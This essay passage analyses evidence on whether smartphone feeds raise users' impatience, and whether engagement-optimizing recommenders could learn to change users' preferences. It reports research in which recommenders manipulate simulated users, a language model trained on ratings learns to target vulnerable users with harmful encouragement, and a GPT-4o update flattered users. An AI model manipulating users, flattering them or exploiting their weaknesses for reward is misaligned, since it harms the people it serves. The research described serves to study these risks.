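They first compared 35 such people with 16 heavy users. They had screened 2,711 people and picked the heavy users from those who scored more than two standard deviations above average on two questionnaires about phone use. The heavy users discounted money more steeply, by about 0.5 standard deviations. Both groups were unusual, and the researchers point out that the heavy users might have been impatient to begin with.

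They then randomly gave smartphones to 12 of the non-users, while 16 others kept their old phones. After three months, everyone took the tests again. The new owners' discounting had not changed detectably compared with the control group's (F(1,23) = 0.7, p = 0.4). They had become less accurate at rapid arithmetic and more anxious about other people's opinions of them. Those changes suggest the phones had some effect, but the researchers tested many outcomes in very few people, so one or both could be due to chance.

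Schulz van Endert and Mohr cite this experiment as a reason to think that impatience leads to phone use and not the reverse. It is too small to support that conclusion. In units of standard deviations, the standard error of a difference between two groups' averages is

√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) = √(1/12 + 1/16) = 0.38.

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. For that, the effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 1.07 standard deviations.

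Hadar and colleagues gained some precision by comparing how much each person had changed. If scores three months apart have a correlation of 0.67, the average across retest studies, this reduces the standard error by about a fifth. But the statistic they report implies that the discounting analysis included only 25 people, which makes the smallest detectable effect about 0.9 standard deviations. Either way, the phones would have had to change discounting by roughly one standard deviation for the experiment to detect it reliably, twice the gap between the heavy users and the non-users. If three months with a phone had made the new owners as impatient as the heavy users, the experiment would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting it.

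A realistic effect is probably much smaller. Even programs designed to teach patience raise it by only about 0.06 standard deviations on average. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 would need

n = 2 × (2.8/0.1)² ≈ 1,570 people in each group.

Testing everyone before the experiment as well would reduce the number of people needed. If the two scores correlate at 0.67, the first predicts 0.67², or 45%, of the variation in the second, which the researchers can remove before comparing the groups. They would then need 1,570 × 0.55, or about 865, people per group, whereas Hadar and colleagues had groups of 12 and 16.

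### Taking apps away

Hardly any young adults still lack a smartphone, so instead of giving phones to people without one, researchers now restrict people's phones or apps. Several of these trials are large enough to detect fairly small effects on patience. However, no trial that restricted apps or mobile internet seems to have then measured delay discounting, though a small or recent one would be easy to miss.

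Most deactivation experiments measured how people felt. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran the largest, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27% of each group $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the 2020 American election, and offered the rest $25 to stay off it for one week. Longer deactivation improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users. The surveys also covered many political outcomes.

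Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health*, tested a broader restriction, blocking internet access on people's phones for two weeks. They measured attention, mental health and well-being, and all three improved. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial in which some participants gave up their smartphones for a week and others cut their use by an hour a day. Life satisfaction, depression and anxiety improved in both groups, and four months later the benefits were stronger among those who had only cut down. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) reports a randomized trial of time limits that measured app use and the time people had available for sleep.

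Allcott, Gentzkow and Song attributed 31% of social media use to self-control problems in a 2020 trial that also had a different focus. In their analysis plan, they proposed to measure the effects of reduced use on smartphone addiction and well-being.

One trial, *Mind over Matter*, did record a fall in impulsivity among students who took an online program to reduce distraction from their smartphones. The students also used their phones less each day, but the program trained them in mindful attention and self-regulation, which could have made them less impulsive even if their phone use had not fallen.

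Adding a discounting test to one of the larger trials would have been cheap, since people give much the same answers to hypothetical questions as to paid ones. The next table shows the smallest effect on discounting, in standard deviations, that each trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting. It assumes that everyone completed the surveys and that the trial of blocked internet split its participants evenly. That trial had 467 participants, according to Healio's *Blocking internet on mobile devices improves well-being, mental health* (2025).

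| Trial | People in the two groups | One discounting test, at the end | With an earlier test as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones for non-users | 12 and 16 | 1.07 | 0.79 |
| Blocked mobile internet | About 233 and 234 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Payments to use social media less | About 500 and 1,500 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Instagram deactivation | About 4,200 and 11,400 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Facebook deactivation | About 5,400 and 14,500 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

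Some participants won't follow the instructions, which makes effects harder to detect. McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone* reports that only 57% of participants installed the app that blocked mobile internet, and only a quarter stayed offline for the full two weeks. Suppose that blocking changes discounting by 0.1 standard deviations for those who install the app and not at all for the rest. The average difference between the groups is then 0.057 standard deviations, and the trial needs roughly 2,660 people per group instead of 865.

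People who give up one app may also spend the time on another. Allcott and colleagues tracked participants' phone use in the deactivation trials and found that most of the time freed by leaving Facebook, and all of the time freed by leaving Instagram, went to other smartphone apps. Someone who replaces Instagram with TikTok is still using a feed that selects videos to keep her watching. If her patience didn't change, that would show only that Instagram was no worse for her patience than whatever replaced it.

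The same trials are a reason for caution about the correlational research. When the researchers analyzed their own data with standard non-experimental methods, the estimated effects on emotional state were wrong in unpredictable directions. Correlations could be more reliable for discounting, but there is no particular reason to expect that.

### Phone use is not the same as using a feed

Most of these studies measured something broader than use of engagement-ranked feeds. An hour on a phone might include messages from friends, a bus timetable and a bank transfer. Even an hour on social media might include private messages and posts from people the user chose to follow. A study could therefore miss an effect of ranked feeds on patience, or find an effect that comes from something else on the phone.

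The experiment in Israel is especially hard to apply to current feeds. When it took place, Instagram still showed posts in chronological order, and TikTok did not exist. The researchers also couldn't tell what participants did in their phones' browsers, so the new phone owners may have spent little time on any feed.

The differences between platforms aren't clear evidence that ranking affects impatience either. Facebook ranks its main feed for engagement, but Pan and colleagues found no link between time on Facebook and impatience. Their results for Instagram also conflict with those of Schulz van Endert and Mohr. These differences may depend more on who uses each platform, or on how accurately students can estimate their time there, than on how it selects posts.

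Laboratory experiments can isolate the effects of short videos more precisely, but so far they have measured abilities such as task switching and alertness rather than discounting. In *Swiping Disrupts Switching*, some participants swiped through TikTok-style clips averaging 25 seconds, while others watched a 30-minute nature documentary on the same phone. The researchers then tested how well participants prepared to switch between tasks. The clips came from the personal feeds of 65 other students, so the experiment reproduced a feed's format but not its personalization. *Acute smartphone use impairs vigilance and inhibition capacities* reports that 45 minutes on a smartphone made people less alert and worse at holding back a response, whereas a documentary did not. These effects might last only until people rest.

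Hadar and colleagues cite an experiment that came closer to measuring patience. A single session on the internet made people more impulsive if they already reported problems with their internet use, but not if they didn't. If feeds work the same way, they might affect only a vulnerable minority, and a trial that reported only the average effect could easily miss this.

A more direct test would randomly assign people on the same app to a feed ranked for engagement or one in date order. Researchers could measure both groups' discounting outside the app, before the change and several months later. People might spend less time on the feed in date order, so the comparison would combine the effects of what they saw and how long they stayed. But it would test the effect of changing the ranking system, which comparisons of heavy and light phone users cannot isolate. Ideally, participants would include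 teenagers, whose patience seems easiest to change. The Facebook and Instagram deactivation trials admitted only adults.

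## Would an engagement optimizer have a reason to shorten users' horizons?

Research hasn't settled whether feeds make people less patient. If they can, and if less patient users engage more, a recommender could end up favoring content that makes people less patient, because engineers repeatedly adjust it to raise engagement. This could happen even if nobody at a social media company wants impatient users.

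### When impatience raises engagement

Suppose a student chooses every evening between a feed worth 5 to her immediately and studying, which brings a benefit worth 20 that arrives 30 days later. If she discounts hyperbolically at a rate of k per day, studying is worth 20/(1 + 30k) to her that evening.

| Discount rate (k) | Value of studying | Value of the feed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.0 | 5 | Studies |
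| 0.10 | 5.0 | 5 | Indifferent |
| 0.15 | 3.6 | 5 | Scrolls |

Raising her k past 0.10 therefore raises engagement. A planning horizon shorter than 30 days would have the same effect.

The optimizer gains only from people near the threshold. Raising k from 0.02 to 0.08 doesn't change what the student does, and neither does raising it from 0.15 to 0.30. Her patience is also irrelevant when the alternative is television, since both are enjoyable immediately. A more enjoyable feed could also get her to spend the evening on it without changing her patience.

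A system could learn to make users less patient only if three things were true:

- Some content raises k more than other content does. If every possible feed affected patience equally, the system would have nothing to choose between.
- The effect arrives within the period that counts toward the system's score. Systems that look ahead have a discount factor of their own. One that counts a click tomorrow as 90% of a click today gives a click in 60 days a weight of 0.9^60, or 0.2%. With a factor of 99%, the weight is 55%.
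- The data reveal the effect. The system doesn't need to measure k or have any concept of patience. It is enough that people who saw certain content later opened the app more often than similar people who didn't.

A large platform could detect a very small difference. Detecting a rise from 50% to 51% in the share of users who open an app on a given evening takes about 39,000 people in each group, a tiny fraction of a service's hundreds of millions of users. It is much less clear that content affects k at all. Courses designed to make people more patient have little effect on adults, and no experiment seems to have tested whether some posts or video formats make people more impatient than others do.

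### Recommenders that plan ahead

Recommenders have traditionally chosen whatever a user is most likely to engage with next. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend toward optimizing long-term engagement instead. Companies usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequences of actions bring the most reward. This training rewards a system for changing a user if the changed user clicks more later.

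An earlier simulation shows how changing users' preferences can increase clicks. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021), a recommender shows simulated users 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The most left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Right-wing posts make her more partisan, which raises her chance of clicking on left-wing posts to as much as 75%. The researchers based this effect on evidence that exposure to the other side can polarize people, but they simplified it heavily.

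The system learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session working out the user's politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and after that it gained clicks because they had become more interested in left-wing posts. Showing the most left-wing user eight right-wing posts instead of left-wing ones loses about 8 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 2.4 clicks. With 15 posts left, the system gains clicks overall if her chance of clicking on a left-wing post rises above 0.4 + 2.4/15, or 56%. It found a way to exploit every user except the centrist. A system could in principle also sacrifice some engagement to make a user less patient, if it more than recovered the loss later.

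Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose tastes change in a more complicated way. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and she values a post more the more closely it matches that direction. Over ten rounds, users drift toward tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy more easily. They also choose less randomly when their tastes are near either of two points on the circle, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving their tastes there. All the users start some distance from both points.

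The researchers trained one recommender to maximize engagement in the current round and another to maximize it over the whole session. They then valued users' choices in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Tastes used to value users' choices | Short-sighted recommender | Long-horizon recommender |
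|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement. It also changed users' tastes so much that their choices had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender shifted users toward the same tastes, but less far.

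The simulation shows that a recommender can have this incentive and act on it. It is weak evidence about how often real systems do so, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setup in which the long-horizon system would behave this way. They also noted that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice.

### Short-sighted rankers and repeated tests

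A system that never looks ahead gets no credit for changing its users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that whether this makes the system safe depends on how engineers choose between versions of it.

In one test, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point immediately and raised it by a full point in the next round. A program trained only on its immediate score should learn not to cooperate, and with the standard training method it almost never cooperated. The researchers then trained many copies in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate were often also gaining points from having cooperated in the round before, so they scored well and spread. With large populations, the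 programs often ended up cooperating, even though each was still learning only from its immediate score.

The same thing happened in a toy news recommender where showing people an article on a topic always increased their interest in that topic. Selecting the best-scoring copies of the recommender made it better at predicting clicks, but also made users' interests drift faster and further.

Repeated A/B testing selects in a similar way. A company shows different versions of a feed to different users and keeps the version that gets more use. Each version may predict only the response to the next post, but the comparison counts everything users do during the test, including any extra visits they make because they have become less patient. Meta already tunes Instagram's weights this way, so this kind of selection doesn't require reinforcement learning.

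Tests select for impatience only if they last long enough. Suppose a certain feed takes three months to raise k, and each test lasts two weeks. By the time users become less patient, the company has moved them into new tests, where their extra visits count equally for every version. The tests therefore don't favor the feed that made them less patient. A company that kept the same people in one test for a year could pick up the effect. Krueger and colleagues rotated programs between environments to prevent this kind of selection, which worked in their simple tests but not in the news recommender.

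A short-sighted ranker could also make users less patient even if it had no incentive to do so. If the clips that people watch longest also make them impatient, the ranker will show more of those clips because people watch them. Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish this from exploitation by asking whether the system recommends anything different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. A ranker that only predicts the next click would recommend the same clips in both cases. Users might end up just as impatient as under exploitation, but the remedy would be different because there would be no incentive to remove.

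### What has happened in deployed systems?

The clearest recent examples of optimizing for short-term reactions come from chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, some of these users said they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them. The model learned to give such replies. When only 2% of users rewarded them, it learned to recognize those users from details in their background and still gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

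Williams and colleagues list short-sightedness as one reason real people might rate harmful replies highly, since users often rate a reply before they experience its consequences. The model in their study could exploit impatience but not increase it, because the simulated users had no discount rate that it could change. But if a system can learn to target 2% of users, it might also learn to make only the most susceptible people less patient.

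A deployed chatbot had a milder problem in April 2025, when OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this may have combined with other changes to cause the flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because it did well in A/B tests. OpenAI soon withdrew the update. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

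So training on immediate reactions, followed by live tests, has already led a company to release an update it didn't want. There is no evidence that the update affected anyone's patience. Users noticed the flattery quickly, but a slow change in their own patience would be much harder to notice.

There seems to be no published evidence from 2025 or 2026 that a deployed recommender has learned to make its users less patient. Companies can raise engagement in more ordinary ways, such as improving their recommendations. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), an experimental study of Netflix, includes a model in which better recommendations steer people away from a popular default and toward the title they already like best. People watch more in this model because the recommendations fit their tastes better, and those tastes stay the same.

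### Tastes are not discount rates

Krueger, Kasirzadeh and Evans, and Carroll and colleagues all model tastes for content, such as topics or political views. None of their simulated users has a discount rate that the recommender can change. This limits what we can learn about patience from the simulations, because a company has less to gain from changing users' patience than from changing their tastes.

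When a recommender changes a user's tastes, the platform benefits because the recommender can pick content to match them. But a user who becomes less patient in general is also more likely to open a rival's app, play a game or go out for a drink. If the platform accounts for a quarter of the time she spends on immediate entertainment, it might get only about a quarter of any increase in that time, whereas it gets all of the increase that comes from strengthening her habit of using its own app.

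Habits also seem easier to change, as the experiment that paid Americans to use social media less suggests. So an optimizer would probably learn to build habits, or to make its content more tempting, long before it learned to change k.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) makes the closest formal link between horizons and engagement. In its model, a recommender can offer a user a tempting item, which holds her attention for longer, or a rewarding item, which she values more. She can refuse tempting items to show the recommender what she really wants, but each time she gives up the enjoyment the item would have brought.

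Let a be the value to her of a tempting item, b the value of a rewarding one, and γ her discount factor from one recommendation to the next. Suppose that other users' behavior leads the recommender to offer tempting items by default, and that one refusal is enough to change its mind about her. If she accepts everything, she gets a every time, which is worth a/(1 − γ) in total. If she refuses once, she gets nothing now and b every time after that, which is worth γb/(1 − γ). Refusing is better if γ is greater than a/b. Shirali expresses this in terms of her effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which has to satisfy

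1/(1 − γ) > b/(b − a).

If the tempting item is worth 8 to a user and the rewarding one 10, she will refuse the tempting item only if her horizon is longer than 5 recommendations. With a horizon of 7, she refuses it and gets what she wants from then on. If her horizon fell to 4, she would accept every tempting item and the recommender would get more of her time, so an engagement optimizer would gain from the change.

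However, γ is fixed in Shirali's model, so the recommender can't shorten anyone's horizon. The model also concerns how many recommendations ahead a user looks within a single session. A student could stop thinking about the next ten clips and still plan carefully for an exam next month.

### Why a company might want patient users

People who use an app too heavily may get tired of it. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2023) models a user's interest as a resource that runs down with use and recovers with rest, with equations ecologists developed for predators and prey. Good recommendations bring users back more often, which lowers their interest, and once it gets too low, their use drops sharply. A system that optimizes only for the next visit doesn't account for this. In simulations based on two real datasets, a system that learned when to suggest breaks achieved more long-term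 engagement than short-sighted alternatives.

*Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) found severe addiction patterns in large-scale data on short-video users, and identified similarity between videos as a main cause of fatigue. The paper suggests that platforms could use such findings to keep adult users coming back without burning them out. But preventing burnout doesn't necessarily protect patience, since someone could scroll happily every evening for years and keep putting off studying.

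A company may also lose very little engagement by serving users well. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform on which most people prefer popular content and a small minority gets much more out of niche content. The platform gets the most engagement by recommending only popular items. An alternative policy starts with a mix and learns from what each user chooses. If the platform cares only about the present, this policy lowers engagement by 10.6% and makes users 29.3% better off. With a discount factor of 0.99 per round, it lowers engagement by 0.12% and makes users 53.4% better off. A small fall in cancellations would easily justify the change.

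A company's long horizon can therefore make changing users more profitable, because the company has longer to recover the cost, but it can also give the company more reason to find out what users really value.

Users who regret the time they spend on a feed may leave it or become more careful. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites surveys in which people said they chose what to watch or read strategically because they knew it would affect their recommendations. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models the effects of such choices. In the model, a person who clicks on everything the system recommends ends up with opinions closer to the recommended content, while one who gradually uses the system less drifts back to her original opinions. If patience worked in the same way, a platform would have to keep people scrolling to keep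 them impatient. But the return to the original opinions follows from the model's assumptions and isn't a finding about real users.

How a company earns its money also matters. A platform that sells advertising usually earns more when people watch more, and *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) notes concerns that this weakens the incentive to invest in quality. A subscription service may earn $10 a month from someone whether she watches for 5 hours or 50, and it loses that income if she regrets the time and cancels. Subscriptions still leave some incentive to shorten users' horizons, because cancelling takes some effort now and saves money later, so a less patient subscriber is more likely to put it off.

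Some businesses benefit when their customers are patient. Suppose a language course costs $50 today and brings a benefit worth $150 in 100 days. Someone with a k of 0.01 values that benefit at $75 and buys the course, while someone with a k of 0.03 values it at $37.50 and doesn't. A company that sells courses or pensions would lose customers if people became less patient, and a platform that depends on such companies for advertising would lose business too.

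### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Even a company that deliberately tried to change its users might not change them much. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters, who first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.

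The hidden arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point of support for a specific proposal (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). At the end of the study, the researchers gave some of the people who had used the ordinary chatbot a single conversation in which it openly tried to change their minds. This conversation moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

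The covert version raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject, even after the researchers changed the platform to encourage conversations about economics. Low exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect, because even among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

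The experiment also found a possible commercial downside. People who had used the covert version thought it was more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations in each case. Their actual use didn't fall detectably during the eight weeks.

An effect of 0.034 standard deviations is small for an individual but could still matter to a large platform. If a feed made its users less patient by that amount, and patience were normally distributed, up to 1.4% of them would cross a threshold like the student's and start choosing the feed over studying. A platform could detect that many extra visits in its own data. A change in patience this small would have been hard to detect even in the very large Facebook and Instagram deactivation trials.

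The experiment bears only indirectly on patience, because it measured opinions about a policy. The chatbot also relied on arguments, whereas a feed would presumably change patience through repeated rewards. People in the covert group had an average of two or three conversations that mentioned basic income, while someone who watches 100 clips a day sees 5,600 in eight weeks. The researchers also wrote the chatbot's instructions and kept them restrained, while an engagement optimizer could try many approaches and keep whatever worked. But they chose basic income partly because they expected views on it to be easy to change, and adults' patience seems hard to change.

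## Whose preferences count once the system has changed them?

Suppose a feed did raise the discount rate (k) of the student in the previous section from 0.05 to 0.15, so that she now chooses an evening of scrolling worth 5 over studying for a benefit worth 20 in 30 days. Each such evening is a loss of 3 by her old rate and a gain of 1.4 by her new one. If we judge the feed by her current preferences, it serves her well, but she has those preferences only because the feed changed them.

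In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically. Each person has a reward function, a rule for scoring what the system does, and the system's actions can change that rule. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He scores the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. If the system adds up his scores as he gives them, the total is positive by the third theory.

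The mathematics doesn't determine which version of Bob to listen to. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same influence can seem desirable if the numbers describe a different situation. If Bob were learning to read music and hated only the first lesson, the system's influence would look like good teaching.

### The later self pays

Once the system has changed Bob's preferences, he at least likes the conspiracy theories he watches. A change in patience is different, because the later self who bears the loss doesn't get the reward. The student enjoys her evening, but 30 days later she goes without a benefit worth 20. Her discount rate doesn't reduce that loss, because by then there is no delay left to discount.

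A discount rate determines how much weight a person gives to her own future benefits. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018), a book on how to make decisions when one's values may change, treats a person as a series of selves, each of which decides on behalf of all the others. The student gives a benefit 30 days away 40% of its full weight at a k of 0.05, and 18% at a k of 0.15. Her later self values the exam result as much as ever but cannot take part in the evening's decision.

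### Judging by what she wants at one moment

The case for using **current preferences** is that the student lives through the evening, so nobody else should decide what it is worth. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders trained by reinforcement learning roughly follow this standard, which is why they can gain by changing the user's preferences. Suppose ten evenings on the feed raise the student's k, and she counts each of them as a loss of 3, for a total loss of 30. With her new k, she counts each later evening as a gain of 1.4, so 22 more evenings make up the loss. Judged by her old k, all 32 evenings add up to a loss of 96.

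Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases in which a system can permanently change a person. If the system can get a higher average score after the change than the best it can get without it, it will always make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence, because some influence raises the score immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click today but makes users trust the service less later, and only a system with a longer horizon would take that later effect into account.

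Judging by **initial preferences** removes the reward for making someone easier to please. At a k of 0.05, an evening on the feed is a loss of 3 no matter how many evenings follow. But this standard also ignores changes that people undergo for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a man's preferences while he still endorses his unhealthy habits of thought, and then keeps encouraging those habits. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

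The initial preferences are also hard to identify. Someone who has used feeds since she was 12 may have no adult preferences from before she used them. If a platform first measured the student's preferences after her k had reached 0.15, this standard would protect the changed preferences.

**Later approval** lets people judge a change with hindsight. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein apply a version of this test to nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented, without removing any options. They say a good nudge should leave people better off by their own judgment. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) admits that this test may not give a clear answer when the nudge itself creates the preference. He imagines a woman whose employer enrolls her in a cheap, basic health plan, which she comes to prefer. Had the employer enrolled her in the expensive plan,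 she would have preferred that one. She would approve of either, so the employer can't use her approval to choose between them.

Later approval can also come from the influence being judged. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) imagines a government that nudges a contented childless person into adopting. The new parent loves the child and is glad of the nudge, but that doesn't seem to make the nudge legitimate. Carroll and colleagues think that judging influence by later approval may give a system even more freedom to influence people than judging it by current preferences, because it ignores everything people wanted earlier. They compare it to training chatbots on people's ratings, which can reward flattery and hiding information.

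When the changed preference is patience, the answer also depends on when someone asks. Suppose the student counts past pleasures in full and discounts future ones at 0.15. The day after scrolling, she compares the 5 she enjoyed with the benefit she lost by not studying, which is 29 days away and worth 3.7 to her, so she is glad she scrolled. The lost benefit is worth more to her as its date approaches, and it reaches 5 when it is 20 days away, since 20/(1 + 0.15 × 20) = 5. After the tenth day, she wishes she had studied, or sooner if past pleasures fade for her. If she scrolls every evening, she will regret the scrolling she did more than ten days ago and still look forward to scrolling tonight.

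Judging a choice by the user's preferences once its downsides arrive is therefore better at detecting harm from impatience than at detecting a change in tastes. But it favors the later self too heavily, because later selves benefit from almost any sacrifice an earlier self makes. In the case of pension saving, Pettigrew rejects this reading of the test because it would justify nudging people into every sacrifice that helps them in old age.

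### Judging by comparison, agreement or plans

Another possibility is to ask what the student **would have wanted without the system**. This standard allows her to grow up and change her mind, but doesn't count changes the feed causes in its favor. Carroll and colleagues object that people's preferences don't always develop well on their own, so the standard rules out help that would make them develop better.

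It is also hard to decide what to compare the feed with. Compared with having no feeds, the feed may have harmed the student, because her k might have stayed at 0.05. But if she would otherwise have used a rival app that raised her k to 0.12, studying would be worth 4.3 to her and she would prefer scrolling anyway. Every company in the market could then defend itself by pointing to the others. An earlier simulation by some of the same researchers used random recommendations as the comparison, which are easy to compute, but nobody would build a feed that way.

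A stricter standard requires agreement among all the user's selves. Carroll and colleagues propose that a system should act only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person might come to have. The feed fails this test because the student with a k of 0.05 objects. Many useful systems would fail too, since one dissenting self is enough to block them. In some of the researchers' examples, including Bob's, the system may not act at all.

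Agreement between a person's earlier and later selves can also be too weak a test. Pettigrew describes someone who values a childless life at 120 and life as a parent at 128. After adopting, this person would value parenthood at only 12 and childlessness at 8. Both selves prefer parenthood, yet adopting would replace a life the person values at 120 with one they value at 12. A feed could have a similar effect by making everything else dull. Suppose a new user values an evening with the feed at 10 and an evening with a book at 9, and a year later values them at 3 and 2. She still prefers the feed, but she enjoys her evenings much less.

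Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, offers a way to avoid this result. On his view, a person's own good depends on how she feels about a life while she is leading it, not on how she would have felt about it had she never led it. The comparison is then between 3 for the feed user's evenings and 9 for the evenings she would have had if she had remained a reader.

Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of what the different selves value. Suppose the person deciding whether to adopt gives her present self three times as much weight as her future one. Parenthood then scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, which is less than 120, so the nudge isn't legitimate. In general, a nudge is legitimate only if the option it promotes scores higher under both the weights the person uses beforehand and the weights she uses afterwards.

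This works less well if a system can create great enthusiasm. In Pettigrew's happier example, the person initially values childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. With the same weights, parenthood scores 38 and the nudge is legitimate. Any later value above 24 would have outweighed the original preference. Pettigrew lets people give little weight to a future self whose values seem alien to them, but this helps only if they can foresee the change.

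Patience raises a further difficulty, because a discount rate is itself a set of weights that a person gives her selves at different times. A feed that raises k changes how much the present self cares about the others, but not how much each self enjoys. The student's old weights favor studying and her new ones favor scrolling, so the feed fails Pettigrew's test. But anything that made an impatient person more patient against her current wishes would fail it too.

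Behavioral economists often take **the long-run view**, which judges a choice by the plans a person makes when neither reward is close. The idea goes back at least to the philosopher David Hume, who, as Żuradzki explains, thought that people judge more reliably from a distance, before attraction to a present good disturbs them. In the quasi-hyperbolic model, taking the long-run view means ignoring β and keeping δ.

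This standard works well if the feed has made the student more drawn to immediate rewards. Even at a k of 0.15, she would choose studying if asked four days ahead, when scrolling is worth 3.1 to her and studying 3.3. Her plans at that distance are the same before and after the change, so the change can't make the feed acceptable under this standard.

The long-run view fails if the feed changes the plans themselves, as it would if the student discounted exponentially and her discount factor δ fell from 0.97 to 0.945. Someone who wants to protect her must then choose between the two values of δ, and the long-run view gives no basis for choosing. Critics also object that it always favors a person's plans over her later choices. Plans can be too austere, and a person who breaks one may know something about the evening that she didn't know when she made the plan.

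### The same test for a school

Lessons in patience, like those Alan and Ertac tested in Istanbul, have the opposite effect to the one in the example. Suppose the lessons lower a child's k from 0.15 to 0.05. (The real effects were much smaller.) The child now gives up something worth 5 today for something worth 20 in 30 days. In the table below, a change passes a standard if that standard counts it as good for the person. The table uses what people want on the day they choose, except in the long-run view.

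| Standard | Feed raises k to 0.15 | Lessons lower k to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | Passes | Passes |
| Initial preferences | Fails | Fails |
| Later approval, the next day | Passes | Passes |
| Later approval, after 30 days | Fails | Passes |
| Preferences without the system | Fails, if k would have stayed at 0.05 | Fails, if k would have stayed at 0.15 |
| Agreement among all selves | Fails | Fails |
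| Long-run view, hyperbolic discounting | Fails | Passes |
| Long-run view, exponential discounting | Depends on which δ counts | Depends on which δ counts |

Most people would accept the lessons and object to the feed. Only two of the six standards in the table, later approval after 30 days and the long-run view, match that reaction. Later approval matches it partly because it is biased toward sacrifice, so it would also approve lessons that turned children into misers. The long-run view matches it for a better reason, since the impatient child already wants to wait when the choice is four days away, and the lessons help her do what she planned. The long-run view is therefore the most useful of the six, as long as the change is in present bias.

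The child also gives something up so that her older self can have more. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that such trades are harder to justify if only physical and psychological continuity joins a child to the adult she becomes. It is then more plausible that somewhat greater benefits to the adult can't fully make up for great burdens on the child. Waiting a week for a few gifts is not a great burden, but the argument would count against a harsher program.

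### What separates the lessons from the feed?

**Consent** to watching videos isn't consent to becoming less patient, and nobody asked the student about that. So although adults choose to open an app and children have to go to school, consent favors the feed less than it first seems to. Real consent to the change would make a large difference. Parfit remarks elsewhere that putting off pleasure can be compulsive. If a compulsive saver signed up for an app that promised to make her less patient, few people would object, so lowering someone's patience isn't always wrong.

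The lessons do better on **openness**. The children knew they were talking about waiting, and they discussed how a person might reasonably choose not to wait. A student who becomes impatient through thousands of small rewards has no argument to disagree with, and the student and the company may both be unaware of the change.

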